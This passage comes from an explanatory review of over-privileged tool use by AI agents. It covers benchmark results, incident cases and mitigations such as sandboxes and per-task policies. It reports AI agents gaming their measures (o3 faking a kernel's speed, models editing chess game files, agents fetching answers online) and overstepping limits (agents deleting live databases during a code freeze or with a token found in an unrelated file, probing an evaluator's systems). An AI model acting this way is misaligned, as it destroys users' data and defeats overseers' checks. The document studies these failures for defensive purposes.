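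By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an over-privileged choice in 3% of scenarios, GLM-5 in 9% and GPT-5.2 in 10%. The rates were higher for Gemini 3 Flash (17%), Kimi K2.5 (22%), DeepSeek-v3.2 (32%), Qwen3.5-397B (33%), Grok 4.1 Fast (37%) and MiniMax-M2.7 (43%). Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B (56%) and Qwen3-8B (65%), had the highest rates. Most of these percentages are sums of the published rates for five types of risk.

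Failed calls account for much of the use of higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Repeating its first call would have finished the task in two turns.

The formal models suggest why failure might matter. An agent that cares only about completing the task has no reason to prefer a narrower or broader tool while both seem certain to work. After an error, the broader tool may look more likely to succeed. The agent would then choose it, because its measure of success includes no penalty for the extra privilege.

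Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce how often it chooses tools with more privileges than a task needs. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the choice itself worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%. Instructing models to use the least privilege necessary also helped, but the effect weakened after failed tool calls.

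### Telling agents which tools are powerful

An agent might choose a broad tool because it doesn't realise how much power the tool has. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding labels to the ToolPrivBench tools. For a request to change one employee's manager, a standard personnel tool had the label "write, cost 3/10", while a tool that writes directly to the employee database had the label "administer, cost 8/10". The scenarios, the temporary errors and the definition of a sufficient tool stayed the same.

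The experiment tested eight models with no labels, with privilege labels, with an instruction to prefer low privileges, and with both. A control condition used notes in the same format about response times. Labels reduced over-privileged choices in every model that made them at a measurable rate. The largest reduction was 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate. The notes about response times had no such effect, so the reduction came from the information about privilege, not just the extra text.

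On most models, however, labels mainly delayed the switch until the agent had tried each standard tool once. The original measure doesn't count such a switch, even though a second call to any of the standard tools would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also measured the share of scenarios that agents completed without any higher-privilege tool. Labels and the instruction together raised this share on seven of the eight models. In the best case it rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so in nearly half of the scenarios the agent still used a higher-privilege tool or didn't finish the task.

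### Larger tool sets and vaguer requests

The *FORTIS* benchmark (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents many more options, with 20 skills and 56 to 62 tools in each of three areas: email, online shopping and file management. A skill is a written guide to one kind of task, including what the agent may do. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, which the agent doesn't see.

In the first test, the agent reads a request and picks one of the 20 skills. The correct answer is the lowest-privilege skill that can handle the request. In the second test, the agent receives a skill's full text and picks tools for a request. The correct answer is the lowest-privilege set of tools that completes the request within the skill's limits. If several sets tie, the one with the fewest tools is correct. The first test has 600 requests and the second has 1,543.

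| Model | Skill too broad, or none chosen | Tools outside the minimum set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 48.6% |

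Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an over-privileged tool in 3% of ToolPrivBench scenarios, but went beyond the minimum set of tools in 56% of requests in the second test. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures are 17% and 61%. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the second test counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even a harmless extra or an equally narrow alternative. Agents in that test also had to pick several tools from a long list, which gave them more chances to include an unnecessary one.

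The wording of the request also made a large difference. Models failed to pick a suitable skill 3–17% of the time when the request made the necessary scope clear, and 75–87% of the time when it hinted at a broader scope than the task needed. In the second test, failure rates were 75–98% where a broader tool required less information from the agent than a narrow one. These figures include cases where the model chose nothing. They suggest that agents, like people, often choose the option that requires less information from them.

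FORTIS shows that the limits written in a skill's text are often not enough. Li and colleagues conclude that the models treat such limits as advice, and that something outside the model has to enforce them. FORTIS doesn't show how much the written limits help, because it has no condition without the skill's text. It also can't show the effect of a failed first attempt, because the agents only name their choices without running any tools.

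### What a needlessly broad choice puts at risk

An agent can choose a broad tool without decoupling the outcomes its user values together. If it answers a question about tomorrow's meetings with a tool that can also read email and files, the user may get the right answer and lose nothing. The tools in both benchmarks are imaginary, so neither benchmark measures what users lose when an agent chooses a broad tool.

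Choosing the broader tool does increase what a mistake can affect. Suppose the agent enters the wrong employee number when it changes someone's manager. The standard personnel tool sends notifications and keeps an audit log, so somebody will probably notice. A tool that writes directly to the database does neither, and another in the same scenario changes every corporate directory at once. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the broader tool lowers the minimum value that unmeasured outcomes can reach.

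Wider access also gives an agent more ways to satisfy a flawed proxy. If the agent's only measure of success is that the new manager's name appears in the record, writing directly to the record scores as well as using the personnel tool, and the measure does not discourage the agent from skipping the checks.

In 116 of the 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios, choosing a higher-privilege tool comes close to decoupling in itself, because those tools avoid validation or approval. An agent that picks one completes the request without the check that normally accompanies it. Qwen3-8B did this in 87% of those scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1%. The reviewers had instructions to accept a tool as sufficient even if it bypassed auditing or safety checks, so "sufficient" covers the literal request but not everything the user might care about.

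An agent that rarely uses higher-privilege tools in testing may use them more often after deployment if the tests contained no errors. GPT-5.2 rarely used such a tool before something had failed, so a developer who saw it ignore an administrator's tool in an error-free trial might first see it use that tool during an outage.

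## Case reports: tools that let an agent meet the measure and miss the purpose

Reports of single incidents can show what an agent does to a real scoring program or a company's live database, which benchmarks with imaginary tools can't. But these reports seldom include a second run with narrower access, so we usually have to work out for ourselves whether the agent had another way to do the same thing.

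### Winning a game and speeding up a program

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had language models play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them. A player normally has to outplay the opponent to win, but these models could also edit the files that stored the game. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the study and reports that in a substantial share of trials, reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 edited those files rather than lose.

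To win, a model that could only submit moves would have had to outplay Stockfish or find a fault in the software that received the moves. Write permission is therefore almost certainly what let these models get around normal play. Permission alone wasn't enough for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed. As in ImpossibleBench's tasks, an honest attempt had little chance of reaching the goal, so the study is weak evidence of how models behave in games they can win.

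*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a case in which o3 scored well on speed without writing fast code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The scorer computed the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, compared its result with that answer and recorded the time. o3's code searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off the step that makes the clock wait for the processor to finish. As a result, the kernel appeared to produce correct results almost instantly.

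To do this, o3 only needed to write code and have it run, as any honest solution would. But its code ran inside the scoring program and could reach the scorer's data and settings. Neither trick would have worked if the scorer had run the kernel as a separate program and worked out the answer only afterwards. The problem depended on where the submitted code ran, so a list of the agent's tools would not have revealed it.

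METR also found that o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench tasks, where it could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea, but notes that RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and use a different scaffold. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, supplying the verifier's code greatly increased successful cheating on the same tasks, which supports the idea that seeing the scoring code makes it easier to bypass. Those agents were instructed to cheat, however, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the code also makes an agent more inclined to cheat.

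People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. This fits the earlier point about the restraints on human workers, but the comparison isn't quite fair because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

An agent can also try to separate two outcomes when its access gives it no way to do so. In one METR task about programming contests, agents often assumed that the answers were somewhere in the environment and wrote code to read them, but the environment contained no answers. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating.

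### Answers found on the web

An agent with web access can give a correct answer without being able to work it out. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. The solver has to break into a system or examine its files to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often post walkthroughs afterwards, and GPT-5 downloaded one from the command line, searched the text for the flag's usual format and submitted the result.

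Without the web, GPT-5 would have had to solve that challenge or find the flag elsewhere in its environment. The latter is realistic, because CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left there by accident. Every model also tried to guess flags on at least one task, but none succeeded.

CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, so that they could install the packages their tasks required. In two cases, o3 used this access to read a newer version of the code that already contained the bug fix. One way was to download the code from GitHub, a site where developers share software. Another was to install the library's latest release with the ordinary package installer and read its source. Blocking only GitHub would therefore have left the installer route open.

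As with any recovered official fix, the bug is gone, but CAISI learned nothing about whether the model could have fixed it alone.

The table compares the two cases above with others in CAISI's logs that needed no web access. In CVE-Bench (third row), agents must exploit a known software vulnerability, and the benchmark checks for an effect on a target server, such as a crash.

| What the agent did | Access it used | Honest use of that access | Did it pass? |
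|---|---|---|---|
| Found a flag in an online walkthrough | web | documentation, packages | yes |
| Read a later version of the code | web | packages | yes |
| Overwhelmed the server with random data instead of using the vulnerability | connection to the target | attacking the target as instructed | yes |
| Disabled a check in the code instead of fixing the bug | editing the source code | fixing the bug | yes |
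| Edited the tests | editing the tests | updating or adding tests | no, because the scorer restored them |

CAISI could remove web access in the first two cases, though this would make honest work somewhat harder. The next two cases required a better check because the agent used the same access it needed for the task. In the last row, the agent had permission but gained nothing from using it.

The rules were also unclear. CAISI had not told agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs on Cybench, and a competitor in an open-book contest might reasonably do so. CAISI therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model knew or should have known that intent. This definition makes sense for judging an evaluation, but it makes CAISI's cases weaker evidence of a willingness to break rules than the case of o3's kernel.

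Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, seems to have lowered agents' overall score by less than half a percentage point in a test by Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. CAISI cites the widely repeated figure of about 15%, but *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests* reports that this drop applied only to the roughly 3% of questions whose answers agents had found on Hugging Face. The agents must still have answered many of those questions correctly without the site, either by working out the answers or by finding them elsewhere online. Scale AI's researchers suspected that there were other sources.

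The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating more narrowly than CAISI does. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), an action counts as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or the rules forbid it. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% according to The Decoder. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target, possibly including the one the model runs on.

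AISI had accidentally made one of its tasks impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but could have worked against less secure systems. Without a connection to the open internet, the model could not have used the outside service. The same model might have been harmless with narrower access, although a solvable task might also have prevented the attempt.

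OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, its models in a cyber evaluation looked for the answers on outside systems, including Hugging Face's, instead of solving the tasks.

### Searches the answer does not rest on

A research agent answers questions by searching the web or a document collection. Users often take a record of searches as a sign that the answer rests on what the agent found. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how training can separate searching from using the results. In this behavior, which the paper calls tool-call hacking, the agent makes proper search calls and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the searches return.

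Developers commonly train such agents on a weighted sum of two scores:

reward = *w* × format score + (1 − *w*) × answer score

The format score is high if the agent writes its tool calls correctly, and the answer score is high if the final answer is right. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the agent already knows the answer to a question. If it makes a well-formed search, ignores the results and answers from memory, both scores are 1 and so is the reward, whatever *w* is. Reading the results can't raise the reward unless the agent doesn't know the answer, so the problem should be worst on questions that a model can often answer or guess without help.

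An agent without the search tool could still answer from memory, and could even invent a citation, but there would be no record of searches to suggest that it had looked anything up. The tool makes that misleading record possible, but it also lets the agent actually look up the answer, so removing it would leave the user with an answer from memory every time.

Ma and colleagues look for two symptoms. One is that the agent relies more and more on a few tools. They measure this with normalised entropy, which is 1 if the agent uses all its tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. An agent with four tools that makes 97% of its calls to one tool and 1% to each of the others scores about 0.12. In their comparison, the score fell during training for DeepResearcher, an earlier research agent. But a low score is ambiguous, because an agent should use web search nearly every time if web search is the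 best tool for nearly every question.

The other, more direct symptom is that neither the agent's reasoning nor its answer changes when someone changes the meaning of the search results. The agent probably wasn't using the results, but it might have rightly disregarded them, as a person may when a source contradicts a fact they know well.

Requiring citations doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ma and colleagues reward the agent for citing search results by their ID numbers, but a program can check only that the cited result exists and that the agent marked it as helpful. An agent could pass that check by citing a result it never used. The researchers therefore add a reward that depends on whether the agent's judgement of helpfulness changes when they alter the evidence.

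They exclude coding tools from their analysis, reasoning that failures there are usually visible, as when a program crashes or returns a wrong value. o3's kernel is an exception because it returned the right values and only the recorded time was false.

### Agents that destroyed data

Developers who let an agent work on an application normally expect it to leave the application's records intact. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.

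The access that mattered was permission to write to the live database during development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". An agent that could reach only a development copy might have run the same commands, but it would have destroyed only test data. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's write permission, so it worked only if the agent complied.

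A better-documented case from April 2026 involves PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before release. When the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, it decided without asking anyone to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found an API token (a string that works like a password for programs) in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send the request to delete the volume, which held the live database.

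The two outcomes were a working test environment and intact customer data. Nobody had given the agent the token for this task, but the agent could read the file that contained it. The token was originally for managing web domains but also allowed deletions in any environment. PocketOS was therefore exposed to much more damage than the intended tools could have caused. If the token had worked only for domains, the deletion request would have failed. The agent could still have damaged the test environment, but that would have been a much smaller loss.

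The people involved disagree about what was most to blame. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Railway's design more than the model's decision. A single request could delete a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replies that the company had built safeguards but the agent bypassed them by using an older part of the API, which ran any properly authorised request because automated scripts had long relied on that behaviour. Both accounts can be right. The design was tolerable while the programs using it followed fixed scripts, but it became dangerous when an agent improvised.

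In both cases, early accounts overstated the loss. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. Railway later recovered PocketOS's database in full, but by then PocketOS had faced about 30 hours of disruption.

### Proxy-seeking and plain error

An agent that destroys a user's database may have been pursuing a flawed proxy, or it may have made a plain error. In proxy-seeking, the harmful action helps the agent achieve what it is told or scored to do, and the agent would take it even if it understood the consequences. If the agent misjudged what its action would do, and correct information would have changed its choice, it made an error.

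o3's kernel is a clear case of proxy-seeking. The trick raised the score, and when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. In other runs of a similar task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it. Backups restored only part of the data. This seems to be a plain error, since destroying real records did nothing for the task and the agent presumably would have stopped if it had known the database was live.

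In the PocketOS case, the agent deliberately worked around the credential problem by deleting the volume and using a token from another file. Losing the customers' data didn't help with that problem, and the agent probably didn't expect it. The Replit deletion also looks more like an error than an attempt to score well, although the agent made the error while breaking an explicit instruction. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin also complained of made-up data, which fits proxy-seeking better because invented records can make an unfinished application look as if it works.

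Sometimes even a full log isn't enough to tell why a model broke a rule. One METR task allows only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones, which the scorer didn't always catch. They may have learned that breaking the rule is rewarded, or may have forgotten the rule.

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence either way. Replit's agent attributed the deletion to panic, but it was also wrong about whether Lemkin could restore the data. AISI found that models, when asked, didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even o3's ten answers show only that it could recognise afterwards that the plan went against the user's wishes, not what it took into account when it wrote the code.

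The distinction affects which failures better models will avoid. A model that checks more carefully which database it is using should make fewer errors like the one Antipov describes. The same skill wouldn't discourage a model from faking a speed measurement, and might help it do so.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can meet the measure and miss the purpose with a particular model, task and set of permissions. A developer whose scorer runs submitted code in its own process has reason to change the scorer after reading about o3's kernel, even if o3 wrote such a kernel only once.

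Like the gym booking, these cases don't show how often this happens. Even evaluators who look for such cases miss some. METR searched one set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs in two ways, by checking for unusually high scores and by having another model read the logs. The searches found five cases of reward hacking in total, but only two appeared in both, so there may well have been more that neither found. Press reports are still more selective, because an agent that edits a TV season without incident doesn't make the news. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covers an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show.

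We also usually can't tell from a case how much was due to access and how much to a more capable model. In CAISI's Cybench logs, only o3 and GPT-5 passed by finding answers online, and CAISI describes both as more recent and more capable. This suggests web access became a problem once models were good enough to exploit it. But CAISI had different numbers of runs for different models, and AISI found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating. Training also matters, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases specification gaming. Agents have gained tools, skill and this kind of training over the same few years, so we couldn't tell from a rise in reported incidents how much each contributed.

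A case is more informative about access when someone changes the access and tries again. Dharna and colleagues describe one such case from a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. One team's controller, trained by reinforcement learning, kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. After physicists at the reactor asked the team not to use that strategy again, the team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it. The retrained controller kept the plasma stable without the strain.

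Withholding a component doesn't always have that effect. In another of their cases, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, to create a circuit that produces a steady electrical signal. They withheld capacitors, the parts that normally set the signal's timing. The algorithm produced a circuit that scored nearly perfectly but generated no steady signal of its own. Instead, it worked as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers.

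## How developers restrict tools in practice

The tokamak team knew which coils to remove because physicists had already seen the controller misuse them, but developers usually have to set an agent's permissions before anything has gone wrong. Their standard guide is least privilege, the 1975 rule that limits access to what a task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave several reasons for it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

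Under least privilege, an accident or error does less damage. Fewer privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and if someone misuses one, there are fewer programs to check. The developer doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, which is useful with agents that find unexpected shortcuts. But least privilege removes only the access a job doesn't need. An agent that repairs code has to edit the code, so it can still hard-code the expected answers.

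Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake then usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices. They wanted protection to be easy to use, so that people apply it routinely. They accepted that a code of ethics, or users' ignorance of computers, might sometimes protect information well enough without technical controls, but an agent may have neither restraint.

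### Files and networks

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can both run shell commands in a sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, so they apply to any command the model writes. Codex uses its sandbox by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it.

In both sandboxes, commands can normally write only to the project folder and temporary folders. An agent told to free up disk space can't do so by deleting the user's photos. Inside the project, it can still delete tests or overwrite unsaved work.

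Developers can also make parts of the project read-only. Codex does this by default for the folder that holds the project's history, and both products protect their own settings, because a command that could edit those settings might expand its own permissions. Making tests read-only, as in ImpossibleBench, stops an agent from deleting them but not from fitting its code to them.

Reading is less restricted. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials, and protects only the credentials the user lists. These defaults would not have hidden the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file.

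A limit on network access might have stopped that agent at the next step, when it sent the deletion request to Railway. Codex runs commands with the network off unless the user turns it on. Claude Code's list of permitted addresses starts empty, and a command that needs an address not on the list normally has to wait for approval. Such a list can also stop an agent from sharing a confidential report. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

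An allowlist limits which addresses an agent can reach, but not what the agent uses them for. This is how o3 could use the package installer to read a finished bug fix in CAISI's tests. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak out.

Restricting only file access or only network access does not work well. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could leak any secret it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

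### Credentials and test copies

Developers can limit what a credential allows and how long it is available. PocketOS's token needed the first limit. In the cloud version of Codex, a set-up phase has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. The system then removes the secrets and starts the agent offline. The agent can't misuse a credential that has been removed, but this arrangement doesn't suit a task that needs one throughout, such as querying a private database.

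For those tasks, Claude Code can mask a credential. Commands receive only a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved addresses. The agent can then use the credential without being able to copy it into a public file. However, its requests still have all the credential's permissions. If the credential allows deleting live data, the agent can delete that data, so masking doesn't remove the need for a credential with narrow permissions.

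*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that narrow tokens require infrastructure to manage and can complicate work that crosses their limits. An agent that issues credentials can also make them too broad. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, which the automated check also caught.

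Developers can also give the agent a test copy of a live system, so that a destructive command like the Replit agent's deletes no real records. The copy helps only if the agent's credentials don't work on the original, because an agent may confuse the two, as Claude Opus 5 did in the case Antipov describes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempts to change the structure of a live database (migrations) among the company's internal incidents.

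A change can also work on the test copy but fail on the live system, which may have more data and more users. Test copies protect the records while the agent works, but they do not establish whether the finished change is good.

### A dependency upgrade

Suppose a web application depends on version 4 of a library, and its developer wants an agent to upgrade it to version 5. The goal is an application that works properly with version 5, and the proxy is a test suite that passes with version 5 installed. The set-up below combines features of Codex and Claude Code. The developer has also made the tests and the list of dependencies read-only.

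| | Without approval | With approval | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | the project, the installed library | – | credentials, other projects |
| Write | source code | tests, list of dependencies | the agent's own settings |
| Run | the build, the tests | saving changes to the project's history | release to users |
| Contact | nothing | the package registry | live systems |

The developer first changes the version number in the list. The set-up phase downloads version 5, and the agent starts offline with no secrets. It runs the tests, finds that several fail because version 5 renamed some functions, and updates the code. None of this requires a prompt.

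One test still fails because it expects dates in the old format. The agent can't edit the test, so it explains the problem, and the developer decides whether the new format is acceptable. Version 5 also needs a newer release of a second library. The developer approves that and runs the set-up phase again. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, makes a similar distinction. By default, it makes an exception for installing packages that the project already lists.

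Finally, the developer reads the agent's changes and merges them into the main version, so the agent can't release its own changes. This applies what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, where an action requires two keys that different people or programs hold.

Under this arrangement, the agent can't pass by deleting tests or changing the list back to version 4, and it can't damage live data or look up another team's solution online. But it could still make the application ignore errors from version 5, or copy the old library's code into the project and keep using it. Either change might pass every test, and both require only permission to edit source code. The developer has to catch them when reading the changes, or write tests that detect them.

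The restrictions also slow down honest work. The agent has to stop twice, once for the outdated test and once for the second library, and may wait hours if the developer is away.

### Permissions for each task

Most of these limits stay the same whatever the user asks for. Companies settled for fixed permissions for their employees, but a language model can write new permissions for each task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a system can narrow access, including which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, and what the agent may pass to that tool.

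In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task. The policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its inputs. An ordinary program checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
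2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this, which requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so the program blocks the call.

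The last step is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. To decide which changes need approval, the system compares the set of calls the old policy allows, *A*(*P*), with the set the new one allows, *A*(*P*′). If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the change adds no calls and takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. Even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the policies, the system can't allow new calls without approval.

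Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without the system and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The success rate for ordinary tasks stayed about the same on both benchmarks.

Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. In the main tests, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

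In a simpler method, a model chooses a list of tools at the start of the task, with no conditions on their inputs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares two versions on 76 AgentDojo tasks, also with GPT-4o. With AgentDojo's own tool filter, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time and agents completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks. With the paper's allowlist, attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time and agents completed 60.1% of ordinary tasks.

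The lower completion rate may be misleading, because the researchers applied the allowlist to recordings of earlier runs and counted a blocked task as failed, whereas a live agent might have found another permitted way to finish. Shi and colleagues found that the tool filter lowered success on ordinary tasks, while the auditing paper describes success as unchanged, but the two papers used different releases of GPT-4o and different selections of tasks. A list of tools is cruder than a list of rules, since it can allow or forbid sending money but can't allow payments only to the user's landlord.

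Other systems narrow the set of tools at every step. AgenTRIM first reconstructs and verifies what each tool does, then filters the tools as the task proceeds. Its developers also tested it on AgentDojo. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes each tool by what must be true before the agent uses it and what the tool changes. The agent sees only tools whose effects help move the task from its current state to the goal. In the upgrade, a tool for submitting the finished change might stay hidden until the tests had run. The paper compares this filter with showing every tool and with keyword search. It measures task success, premature actions and calls to the wrong tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes "risk-aware causal gating" to apply least privilege.

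These methods should help most when the task doesn't require the harmful action. A rule that let Andrew's assistant change only his own bookings would have stopped it from removing the other gym member, and a sensible policy for a routine job in PocketOS's test environment would not have allowed deleting a storage volume. The prompt injection results are good evidence for this, because an attacker usually wants something unrelated to the user's request.

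They are much weaker evidence about an agent that games its proxy using only the tools its task requires. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as a web page that persuades an agent to book one hotel over another when it may book either. An agent that makes the application ignore errors from version 5 also stays within its permissions.

The filter in *ToolChoiceConfusion* could still let an agent satisfy the proxy without meeting the developer's actual goal. If the developer describes the required state as "all tests pass", the filter counts a tool that deletes files as relevant, because deleting the failing tests leads to that state.

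Policies can also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. If a policy is too narrow, legitimate tasks fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks stopped.

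### One tool that contains many

A rule about a tool is useful only if the tool does something fairly specific. Permission to use a shell, for example, includes permission to delete files, install software and contact other computers, unless something else prevents this.

Many users grant nearly full shell access without explicitly allowing every command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for some kind of shell command. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do most of what a shell can. If these percentages refer to all users, almost half had given the agent full or nearly full shell access, but the share was about a quarter if they refer only to users with a standing permission.

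One remedy is to divide the shell into smaller tools. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex list and view proposed code changes without approval, but the rule doesn't cover merging them. Lists of allowed actions get long because every new kind of work needs another entry.

A sandbox doesn't need the lists because it limits which files and network addresses any command can reach. But it can't block harmful edits to a permitted file without also blocking honest ones, and some programs don't work inside it. Docker, which runs software in containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. If the user exempts a command from the sandbox, that command runs with the user's full access. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

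Mouse control is even harder to restrict, because the same action can open a document or delete it. Shi and colleagues don't cover agents that work by clicking on a screen in their rules, but they suggest limiting clicks to one region, such as a single application's window. Judging by Stein's figures, general-purpose tools of this kind seem to be spreading, so rules about named tools may cover a shrinking share of what agents do.

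### Harm from permitted steps

The agent in the upgrade is allowed to read the tests and edit the source code. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let it write code that recognises the tests. Developers mostly set permissions one resource at a time, so no setting covers the combination.

Progent has a similar limit. Its policy changes during a task, but *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such systems check only the agent's next call, not its earlier ones. A rule that covered earlier calls could stop an agent from posting publicly after it has read customer records. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), some developers reported controlling combinations of tools to keep sensitive data out of inappropriate services. Nine of the 35 participants described more basic controls on which data and tools an agent could access.

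A risky combination of tools can also be spread across several agents. One might read personnel files while another sends email to customers, and the risk appears only when they exchange information. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across a company's agents before any of the agents run.

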